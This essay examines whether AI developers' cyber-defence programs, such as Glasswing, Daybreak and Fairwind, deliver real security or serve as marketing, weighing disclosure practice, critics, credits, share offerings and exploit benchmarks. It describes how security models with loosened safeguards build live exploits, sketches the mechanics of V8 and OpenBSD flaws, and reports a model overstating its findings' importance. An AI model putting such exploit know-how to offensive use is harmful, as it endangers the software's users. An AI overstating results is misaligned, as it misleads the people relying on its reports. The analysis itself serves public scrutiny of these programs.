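# Are AI Developers' Cyber-Defense Programs Substance or Marketing?

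## What the programs are and what they are accused of

Since early 2026, several large AI developers have run programs that give selected defenders (security teams, software makers and public agencies) their best tools for finding software flaws. The defenders get a model before the general public does, or with fewer restrictions. The best known of these defender-first programs are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

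Both companies sell access to the models and have publicised what the models found, so people have asked what the programs are for. When Glasswing launched, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose writer disclosed a fiancé at Anthropic, noted that AI labs' ominous pronouncements about their own work can come across as "a strange new form of marketing hype". Seven months later, the researcher Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compared 217 fixes with 37,966 reported findings. Anthropic (2026), which counted differently, claimed 629 patches.

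### The programs

OpenAI moved first, announcing a pilot on 5 February 2026 in which its models refuse fewer requests from security workers who verify their identity. It also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive teams (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

Anthropic followed on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 6 October Anthropic said Glasswing's members would move into one tier of a broader Cyber Verification Program, to which any qualifying security professional can apply.

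Daybreak began on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It combined the Trusted Access scheme with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and a network of security vendors. In August OpenAI split access into Daybreak Blue, for general models with loosened safeguards, and Daybreak Red, for models trained specially for security work. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion, mostly in subsidised access, training and support rather than cash.

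Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), published the day after Daybreak's debut, introduced MDASH, a system in which more than 100 AI agents search code for flaws, debate each other's findings and try to prove them. Microsoft opened it to a small set of customers in a private preview. It is a slightly odd fit among these programs because it achieved its headline benchmark score with models that anyone could already buy, so Microsoft mainly restricted access to the software around the models.

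Google's program came last, in July, when *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get the company's new security model. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published prices or selection criteria. The arrangement became the Fairwind Program on 2 September, when *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced more than 650 partners and a newer model. Members must limit access to their internal security staff and use multi-factor authentication.

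Developers usually restrict a model in two ways: they train it to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate automatic filters that screen requests for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes what happens when a user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework. The ordinary model declines. The same model under Trusted Access writes the code for a local test machine but declines to run it against a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive version, builds the live attack too. Special training made a large difference in the next generation. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on a set of advanced security requests, GPT‑5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue,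 while the specially trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied with 95.0%.

The companies also differ over whom to let in. Anthropic began with a short list it drew up itself. OpenAI has objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI had admitted thousands of individuals and organisations by May.

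### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Following a single flaw is the easiest way to learn the field's vocabulary. OpenAI describes one that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code on web pages. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values into whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly assume the position was inside the list and leave out the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the list.

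That is a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use. Google did not know about it and so had no fix, which made it a zero-day. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A serious exploit often needs a chain of several vulnerabilities. V8 confines this sort of damage to a protected region of memory, so an attacker would need a second flaw to get out, and the model found one.

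A model's report is only a candidate finding until a person has checked it, because models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist or that no attacker could reach. In the V8 case, OpenAI's researchers validated the work and then told Google privately. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw to the software's maintainers and withholds the details until they have fixed it or a deadline has passed. This period, called the disclosure window, is commonly 90 days, which is the default in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the window to 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's Project Zero,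 a team that hunts for zero-days, plans to shorten its window from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

Google fixed the V8 flaw and gave it the identifier CVE-2026-15903, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of most known vulnerabilities. Many open-source projects use a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) as well or instead. The V8 flaw is now patched upstream, meaning the project responsible for the code has repaired it, but users remain exposed until they install the repaired version. For a browser, that may take days. A flaw in an open-source library can expose users for much longer, because every product containing a copy of the library has to adopt the fix and then get its customers to update. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's open-source work,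 noting that a project can accept a correction while systems that use the software still run the old code.

Private reporting protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims for weeks or months. In the post about V8, OpenAI also mentions over 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that it does not name. It may well have good reason to withhold the name, but readers have to take the number on trust. Anthropic's disclosure ledger is a partial remedy. As *About this dashboard* explains, the company publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the written details of each finding. Nobody can work back from the hash to the details, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The ledger therefore proves that Anthropic had written something down by a certain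 date, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

### Why give defenders access first?

The argument for these programs assumes that no single company can keep the capability to itself. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at security to general progress in coding and reasoning, which every rival is also pursuing. In February, OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang could find and use them cheaply. If that is roughly right, withholding the capability from everyone would leave in place some flaws that defenders could have fixed before attackers found them. The flaws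 defenders find are likely to be ones attackers would have found too, because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, as Anthropic argued when it shortened its deadlines.

How much the head start helps depends on whether defenders can ever run out of flaws to fix, which nobody knows. In Stamos's optimistic case, the number of flaws is huge but finite, and defenders could fix them all. In his pessimistic case, each new model uncovers kinds of flaws that no one had imagined, and the work never ends. The argument is also only a reason to give defenders access before attackers. It doesn't establish when, or whether, everyone else should have the model.

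### Four claims inside one accusation

To call a program "marketing" is to run together at least four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. The program builds the developer's reputation.
2. It creates sales.
3. It deflects regulation, or shapes it to suit the developer.
4. It justifies releasing a dangerous model.

If a developer runs a program mainly for its reputation, it will probably make most of its announcements around model launches, emphasize large totals and alarming examples, and disclose little about findings that were false or never fixed. Publicity alone is weak evidence of this motive, because a developer whose program fixed many vulnerabilities would publicize that too. Whether the developer publishes unflattering numbers is better evidence.

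If the sales claim is right, participants will overlap heavily with customers, free credits will give way to a price list, and firms able to pay will get more attention than volunteers who maintain open-source code in their spare time. Some of this is already public. Anthropic's launch announcement gave the price after the credits ran out, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill), and Flynn lists Google Cloud customers first among Fairwind's intended members. Commercial ties can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it works with security vendors because their products can turn a model's capability into protection for customers. If a defender pays for a model and then uses it to fix serious flaws, the sales claim would be true but fairly harmless.

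The accusation about regulation has two versions. A developer trying to deflect rules would cite its program to lawmakers as a reason not to impose duties, and would keep its own commitments voluntary and vague. A developer trying to shape the rules would propose standards that its own program already meets and its competitors' programs do not. Anthropic invited other companies to help set standards for the industry and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. That invitation is consistent with both an attempt to shape the rules and a sincere request for help. If a developer supported binding rules that would cost it money or delay its products, that would be evidence against both versions of the accusation.

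The word "justifies" in the release claim is ambiguous. It could mean that a program gives a developer a good reason to release a model, or merely an excuse. If the program is an excuse, one would expect the developer to release on its commercial schedule whatever the state of repairs, and to avoid saying in advance how many flaws defenders must fix or how long a head start they must have. If it is a reason, one would expect the developer to delay release until some such condition is met. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said its eventual goal was for users to deploy models of this class safely and at scale. It made this conditional on progress on safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs, and set no target for repairs.

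Of the four, the release claim probably matters most for public safety. Undeserved praise for a program misleads people, but using the program as a pretext for release may also give attackers access to the capability sooner.

### Security-washing and the question of motive

The general worry resembles greenwashing, which Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, describe as misleading consumers about a firm's environmental performance or a product's environmental benefits. On their account, greenwashing requires both poor environmental performance and favourable communication about it. By analogy, security-washing is claiming more public security benefit than a program delivers. This definition depends on how far the claims exceed the results, so a program with substantial results can still be security-washing if its publicity greatly overstates them.

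Often the gap comes from what a firm leaves out. *Greenwash* models a firm that chooses which environmental facts to disclose and an activist who may audit the firm and penalise it for publishing good facts while hiding bad ones. In the model, more activist pressure deters greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less. Developers with defender-first programs may respond to criticism in the same way. Garrity could total Anthropic's unfixed findings because Anthropic keeps a ledger. OpenAI publishes counts for Patch the Planet, its open-source repair project, on its *Daybreak* page, while Google's announcement of Fairwind gives the number of partners but not the number of fixes. If critics audit only the developer that publishes the most data, the others have a reason to keep theirs private. A fair comparison has to apply the same questions to every developer and treat missing data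 as a finding about the program that lacks it.

The useful test of these programs is whether what a developer claims matches what happened. The developer's motives do not settle much, since companies often do useful things for money and a well-intentioned program may fix nothing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* is plainly promotional. It also reports that Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software, that MikroTik released fixes, and that CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. If the account is accurate, people who run those routers and install the updates are safer, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

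Microsoft's announcement is a small example of this. Half of the post reports results and half promotes the product, including an invitation to sign up for the preview. Microsoft credits MDASH with finding 16 vulnerabilities in that day's Windows update, four of them critical. But the post gives April as the patch date for two of the critical ones, so Microsoft had already fixed them a month earlier. The flaws and fixes were real, but the headline was slightly inaccurate.

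Additionality, the benefit that would not have occurred without the program, is harder to establish. Microsoft already employs specialist teams to attack Windows and find its weaknesses, and those teams worked with MDASH on these findings. They might have caught some of the 16 without it, and Microsoft gives no estimate of how many.

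## How the programs build reputation and sales

### The Glasswing launch

On 7 April Anthropic published two quite different accounts of Mythos Preview. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, written for a general audience, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written for security researchers, explained at much greater length how the team had run the searches and which results it could not yet show.

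The announcement gave three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The third was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

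Carlini and colleagues were more modest, writing that the FFmpeg flaw was not of critical severity and would be hard to turn into a working attack. Of the three examples, then, only the Linux chain lets an attacker take over a computer, and the attacker must already have an account on it. Carlini and colleagues also reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and conceded that their vagueness about the rest made some claims hard to verify. According to a footnote, the model's 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with two for its predecessor, attacked a test version without the sandbox that normally contains such damage. Anthropic left all of these qualifications out of the announcement. It did publish them on the first day, which counts against the charge of pure publicity, but it put them where fewer people would read them.

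Few outsiders seem to have checked anything that day, but the programmer Simon Willison looked for the patches (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). The table shows how much an outsider like him could check.

| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider could check on 7 April |
|---|---|
| A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | Nearly everything about the flaw: OpenBSD had issued the fix on 25 March |
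| A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg | The published explanation, against FFmpeg's public code |
| A chain of flaws giving control of Linux | Less: Anthropic said maintainers had fixed them, but Willison was unsure which flaws it meant |
| 181 working Firefox exploits | Nothing directly, without access to the model |
| Named categories of unpatched flaws, each with a cryptographic fingerprint | Only that Anthropic had committed to some document, which it promised to reveal later |
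| Thousands of high-severity flaws | Nothing: Anthropic was extrapolating from 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed |

Readers who could not test the model could still see who had joined. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, plus one bank, JPMorganChase, and several had already used the model for weeks. Their participation carries some weight because they knew more than the public did and had reputations to protect. But many of them also had money at stake. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were going to sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November, at least five of the eleven launch partners had a direct interest in its success. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains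 since* (2026), and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to buy shares in a private placement.

By refusing to release the model, Anthropic also signaled to customers and governments that it had something unusually powerful and was willing to forgo sales for safety's sake. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not offering commercially. Withholding a model was an older tactic. Fortune (2026) recalled that in 2019, when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI, that company initially withheld GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text.

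Much of the remaining publicity came from the press. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, collected examples, starting with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who broke off from writing about a war with Iran to call Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and to declare that superintelligent AI was arriving early. Anthropic had made a large but narrower claim, that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, so some of the exaggeration was Friedman's own. Still, Anthropic had chosen the examples and the adjectives. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, Tom's Hardware walked back its first story within a week and told readers that people had reviewed only about 198 of the "thousands" of findings.

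### The OpenBSD flaw and its price

The OpenBSD flaw was Anthropic's lead example, and critics and supporters have both used it to argue about cost.

Computers send data over the internet in numbered pieces. When some pieces go missing, the receiver can report which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the holes it still has to fill. OpenBSD has supported this feature, called selective acknowledgement, since 1998. After each report, OpenBSD deletes any holes that have been filled and adds any new hole to the end of the list. The code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible, but not the start.

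By itself that omission was normally harmless. But if a single report both deleted the only hole on the list and required a new one, the system would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and crash. For this to happen, the start of the range had to be both before the hole and after the last data the receiver had acknowledged. An attacker could meet these seemingly contradictory conditions because the numbers wrap around to zero after about four billion. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other, which shows the correct order only when they are less than about two billion apart. A start about two billion away could therefore appear to come before the hole and after the acknowledged data.

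Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public code. It was a new check that ignores any report whose range starts too early, and the lines around it were about 27 years old. This confirmed that the flaw was real and old, but Anthropic's statement is still the only evidence that the model found it without human help.

Carlini and colleagues say the search cost under $20,000. They ran the model about a thousand times, telling each copy to concentrate on a different file. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they noted that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $50 understates the cost of finding it. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, each cost roughly $500, though they did not say how many were genuine vulnerabilities. They considered the crash flaw the most serious of the findings.

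Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on work that produced dozens of findings, including a flaw that an attacker could exploit to crash firewalls repeatedly, though not to take them over. Ta Nea reports two criticisms that misstate these facts. Marcus Hutchins, the malware analyst who helped stop the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, objected to spending the money on a flaw that was not exploitable, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, summed up the argument by saying this was a lot of money for a single bug. Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) gives a more accurate version of Hutchins's complaint, in which he describes the flaw as a type that typically causes a crash and does not give an attacker control.

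He argued more persuasively that few researchers had a reason to study OpenBSD's code, because it has a market share of about 0.1% and no bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws). The flaw's age may therefore reflect how little anyone was paid to look for it more than how hard it was to find. I think this weakens the example as proof of the model's skill but strengthens the case for the program. If flaws survive because nobody pays for the search, a company that searches for free is addressing the cause.

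The $20,000 appears to cover model use across the whole search, including the runs that found nothing. It would not cover the salaries of the people who built the search system, the contractors who check reports before Anthropic sends them, the OpenBSD developers who wrote the fix, or the training of the model. Hutchins also suspected that the figure reflects the price Anthropic charges for tokens, not what it spends on computing. Red Hot Cyber infers from Anthropic's venture capital funding that the true cost could be lower, but such funding would point the other way, since it allows a company to sell below cost. In either case, a customer can use the figure to estimate roughly the price of such a search, but not Anthropic's cost of providing it.

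### The critics and their replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's message about Mythos "fear-based marketing". He may have been right, but he had an obvious interest in making a rival's launch look inflated, and his description soon fit OpenAI too. Ten days after the Glasswing launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that OpenAI had announced its own model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which it considered too dangerous for the general public. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) warned that attackers were moving faster than many security teams could respond, and closed by inviting readers to contact their security provider or OpenAI's sales team.

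Schneier has no competing model to sell, and his view hardened. In April, writing with David Lie, he compared Anthropic's announcement to a highlight reel, because the public had seen the model's successes but not how often it reported flaws in sound code. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. But he wrote that none of this was an indictment of Anthropic, and he took its decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness. He wanted independent auditing and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

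By June he was less patient. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he called the program "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims until people commonly believed that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, which he said was untrue. He added that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed fishy. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could hardly be so sure the claim was false while also saying that Anthropic had withheld the data needed to judge it. That seems right, because the missing data justified doubting the claim but not asserting the opposite. Schneier was also talking only about finding flaws. Epoch AI compared the model's scores on about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that it was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

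Newport complained that Anthropic had presented steady progress as a sudden leap. Two months earlier, it had used almost the same words to credit an older model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. On a standard security benchmark, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport called solid but incremental. Those scores also mean that the newer model failed about half as often. Newport concluded that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

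The rule is sensible, but Newport did not apply it to the critics he quoted. He cited two tests in which small, cheap models had apparently matched Mythos. A reader pointed out that these were the same test, reported by two people, and that the testers had given the small models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Finding a flaw in a whole operating system is much harder. Anthropic's claims and the doubts about them both spread online with few people checking them.

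In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also bet that the danger was smaller than advertised, but he praised Anthropic's "admirable restraint" and said the consortium was probably a good thing. He passed on a friend's observation that outsiders need government oversight because they cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing. This point is more useful than the accusation of hype, since a company could have published the same announcement whether it was sincere or cynical.

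Alex Stamos and Willison defended the restriction itself. Stamos, now chief product officer at the security firm Corridor, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary", because he expected criminals to have comparable tools within months. Willison admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was warranted this time. As evidence, he cited the OpenBSD patch and accounts from people who maintain open-source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said that AI-written security reports had gone from almost worthless to good about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them.

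Most of those reports presumably came from models that anyone could already buy. The reports support Willison's view that the danger was real, but also Newport's view that Mythos was part of a longer trend.

The two sides were largely addressing different questions. Stamos and Willison argued that Anthropic should hold the model back, and Schneier and Marcus more or less agreed. The critics mainly objected that the publicity claimed more than the evidence supported. A reader can accept both positions. If Anthropic exaggerated the danger, restricting the model delayed other customers' access by some months. If it did not, releasing the model at once could have helped a great many criminals carry out attacks. That difference is a decent reason to tolerate caution on thin evidence, but it does not justify newspapers reporting that evidence as established fact.

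### Free credits and paying customers

Glasswing's largest gift was the $100 million in usage credits for Anthropic's own product. Of the $4 million in cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. A volunteer maintainer can use credits to find flaws but needs money to pay somebody to fix them.

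A credit usually costs the giver less than its face value. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders use the full $100 million at list price, that serving the model costs Anthropic 40% of that price, and that they would have bought 10% of the usage anyway. Anthropic then loses $10 million in sales and spends $36 million serving the other $90 million of usage. The total is $46 million, less than half the advertised sum, and it falls further if some credits go unused. The same reasoning holds whenever the list price is well above the cost of serving the model.

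Anthropic probably wasn't selling tokens below cost overall, since it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal. If it had been, the credits would have cost it more than their face value. When a company is short of computing capacity, a free user may also take the place of a paying one, and the cost of a credit then rises towards its list price. This may have happened, since the German report *Anthropic-IPO* says that in the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing that it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

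Even at face value, the $100 million in credits was about 0.3% of Anthropic's $33.24 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so the company could easily afford it. The credits may still have been valuable to the people who received them. At the price Anthropic reported for searching OpenBSD, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of the same size, and a small open-source project probably could not have paid for one.

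Credits also bring in customers. A security team that spends months building its routines around a model will find it inconvenient to stop using it when the credits run out, and Anthropic told participants from the start what they would then pay. Software companies often use free trials this way, and this one was more attractive because outsiders could not buy the product.

OpenAI has built a more elaborate sales channel. Its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which it expanded in August, gives restricted models to consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC and to security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which use them in their own products and services. OpenAI specifies that access does not pass to the partners' customers, so a company that wants this kind of help must either apply for access itself or hire a firm that has it. The restriction makes the partners'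 services more valuable, and OpenAI can sell through firms that already know the customers.

There is a reasonable security argument for the same arrangement. A partner can verify who is asking, limit a test to systems its customer owns and help install a fix. OpenAI says that a vulnerability report doesn't protect anyone until somebody acts on it. Because the arrangement is both a sales channel and a safety measure, it is hard to tell how much of the design is due to each purpose. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks joined OpenAI's program and were also launch partners in Glasswing, so their endorsement of either program means somewhat less.

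OpenAI's later $1 billion commitment is harder to explain as an attempt to win large customers. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants defenders to use the support within six months and gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. Ordinary businesses have to go through OpenAI or a vendor. Most of the intended recipients have little money, whereas a program run for sales would be expected to favour those able to pay.

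The total still needs the same scepticism as Anthropic's, because most of it is not cash and subsidised customers may still be paying something. The public would learn far more from a breakdown of how much recipients used, and at what price, than from the headline figure.

### What the share offerings reveal

Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when it launched Glasswing. Fortune put the company's value at around $380 billion at the time and suggested that withholding the model could benefit it in the long run. The blog Flying Penguin, which Ta Nea quotes, treated the timing as suspicious, and so did one of Schneier's readers in June.

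The sequence looks convenient. *OpenAI files for IPO* reports that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares.

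Anthropic's prospectus warned that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks, and described the company's guardrails and trusted access programs as ways to block such misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic wanted investors to see restricted access as a control on a business risk. In April, by contrast, it had talked mainly about the flaws that defenders would find.

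Readers can disagree about whether the prospectus also played up the dangers of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that warnings made up nearly a third of the filing and that some concerned existential danger, but it also quoted Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The blogger Zvi, who read the document closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal company. If he is right, that counts against the theory that Anthropic advertised danger to sell shares, though alarm may be more persuasive to buyers of security tools than to investors.

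OpenAI's position is harder to examine because it filed confidentially in June, four weeks after Daybreak's debut, and the public could not see how the filing described the program to investors. Eadicicco and Duffy reported that OpenAI had not settled on a date and expected some of its plans to be easier to carry out as a private company.

Timing can show that a company had a motive and an opportunity, but not that the motive drove its decision. A business growing as fast as Anthropic is nearly always close to some fundraising event, so almost any launch date in 2026 would have looked suspicious. Nobody can isolate Glasswing's effect on the share price either, because Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier, and that alone would have excited investors.

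Some of the timing also fits a less cynical explanation. OpenBSD had issued its fix two weeks before the launch, and partners had been using the model for several weeks, so work was under way before the publicity began. Microsoft and Google, which have been public companies for decades, started similar programs with no share offering to promote. Internal messages would be better evidence of manipulation if they showed that Anthropic chose the launch date to suit its bankers or held back finished results until they would help sell the shares.

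## Whether independent tests support the capability claims

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it claimed that Mythos Preview was very good at attacking software, well ahead of other models, and dangerous enough to withhold. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others.

Who ran each test also matters. A developer's own tests deserve the least trust, because the developer chooses what to test and what to publish. Outsiders who rely on the developer's staff or money are somewhat more independent. Partners who try a model on their own software are also somewhat more independent because they can check the results themselves, but they have usually let the program use their names. The best evidence comes from organizations with nothing to sell, though they can still design a poor test. None of the tests of Mythos Preview was fully independent, because Anthropic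 decided who could use the model.

### The Firefox exploit test

Anthropic ran the Firefox test itself and described it in the model card. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147, and asked the model to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it to another folder. Anthropic ran five trials per group, 250 in all. Each trial earned half marks for partial control of a crash and full marks for full code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choosing. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox and other protections of the real browser. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

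According to *Firefox 147*, an outside transcription of the card's charts, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. Out of 250 trials, that is 181 and two successes, the same numbers of exploits that Carlini and colleagues reported at launch. So the "181 working exploits" were successful trials, not 181 different ways to attack Firefox.

Almost every success used the two easiest bugs, even when the trial started from a different crash. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, the rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%, or about 11 trials if it again ran 250. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, compared with 84.0% before.

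The 72.4% figure shows how often the model succeeds when at least one very good bug is available. This includes the skill of recognising that bug among dozens, and a real attacker would also pick the easiest way in. The 4.4% figure is a better guide to how the model handles harder bugs. Even there it did better than Opus 4.6, whose rate of full code execution was about zero. Neither figure measures the ability to break into a complete browser or to find flaws, which Opus 4.6 had already done.

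Anthropic also reported in the card that the model failed to find any new way to escape when an outside tester put it in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

### Benchmarks that outsiders built

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skill on a much wider range of software. It used 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the model received a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to develop an attack. To succeed, it had to retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running code without permission. A second AI system then checked that the model had used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

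Academics designed the benchmark, but the paper also has authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Nicholas Carlini, the first author of Anthropic's launch post. The companies commented on the design, provided access and helped run some experiments. The academics obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic, so those results count as supported rather than independent.

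| Model | All 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM‑5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, which is hard to dismiss as marketing. But GPT‑5.5 exploited about three quarters as many as Mythos Preview and did better than it on the Linux kernel.

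The 157 successes are 17% of the total, which understates the model's skill because some of the flaws probably cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the flaws can. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws. However, these scores come from runs with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues found that switching them on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero.

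*ExploitBench* (2026) is narrower but leaves the usual defences on. It uses 41 flaws in V8 and, as Epoch AI explains, gives credit for up to 16 steps towards running arbitrary code. The grader runs each exploit several times with memory arranged differently, so an attack that depends on a lucky address fails. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* cited both benchmarks as showing that Mythos Preview performed best. Outsiders have less to check for ExploitBench. Epoch AI could download full records of the other models' attempts, but it had to rely on scores from the benchmark's website for the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received.

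Anthropic also gave XBOW, a firm that sells automated security testing, access to the model. XBOW (2026) called the model a significant step up over all existing models on XBOW's test of attacks against web applications, and extremely powerful at auditing source code. The firm also found that the model was weaker at confirming that exploits worked and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. Anthropic's one-sentence summary of XBOW's results includes only the praise. The test is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details with the company.

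### Simulated attacks on company networks

The most independent results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models and does not sell any. It still depends on developers for early access.

An exploit is only one part of an attack on an organisation. The attacker also has to explore the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. AISI tests these skills in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where each weakness leads to the next. The security firm SpecterOps helped design and build them, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

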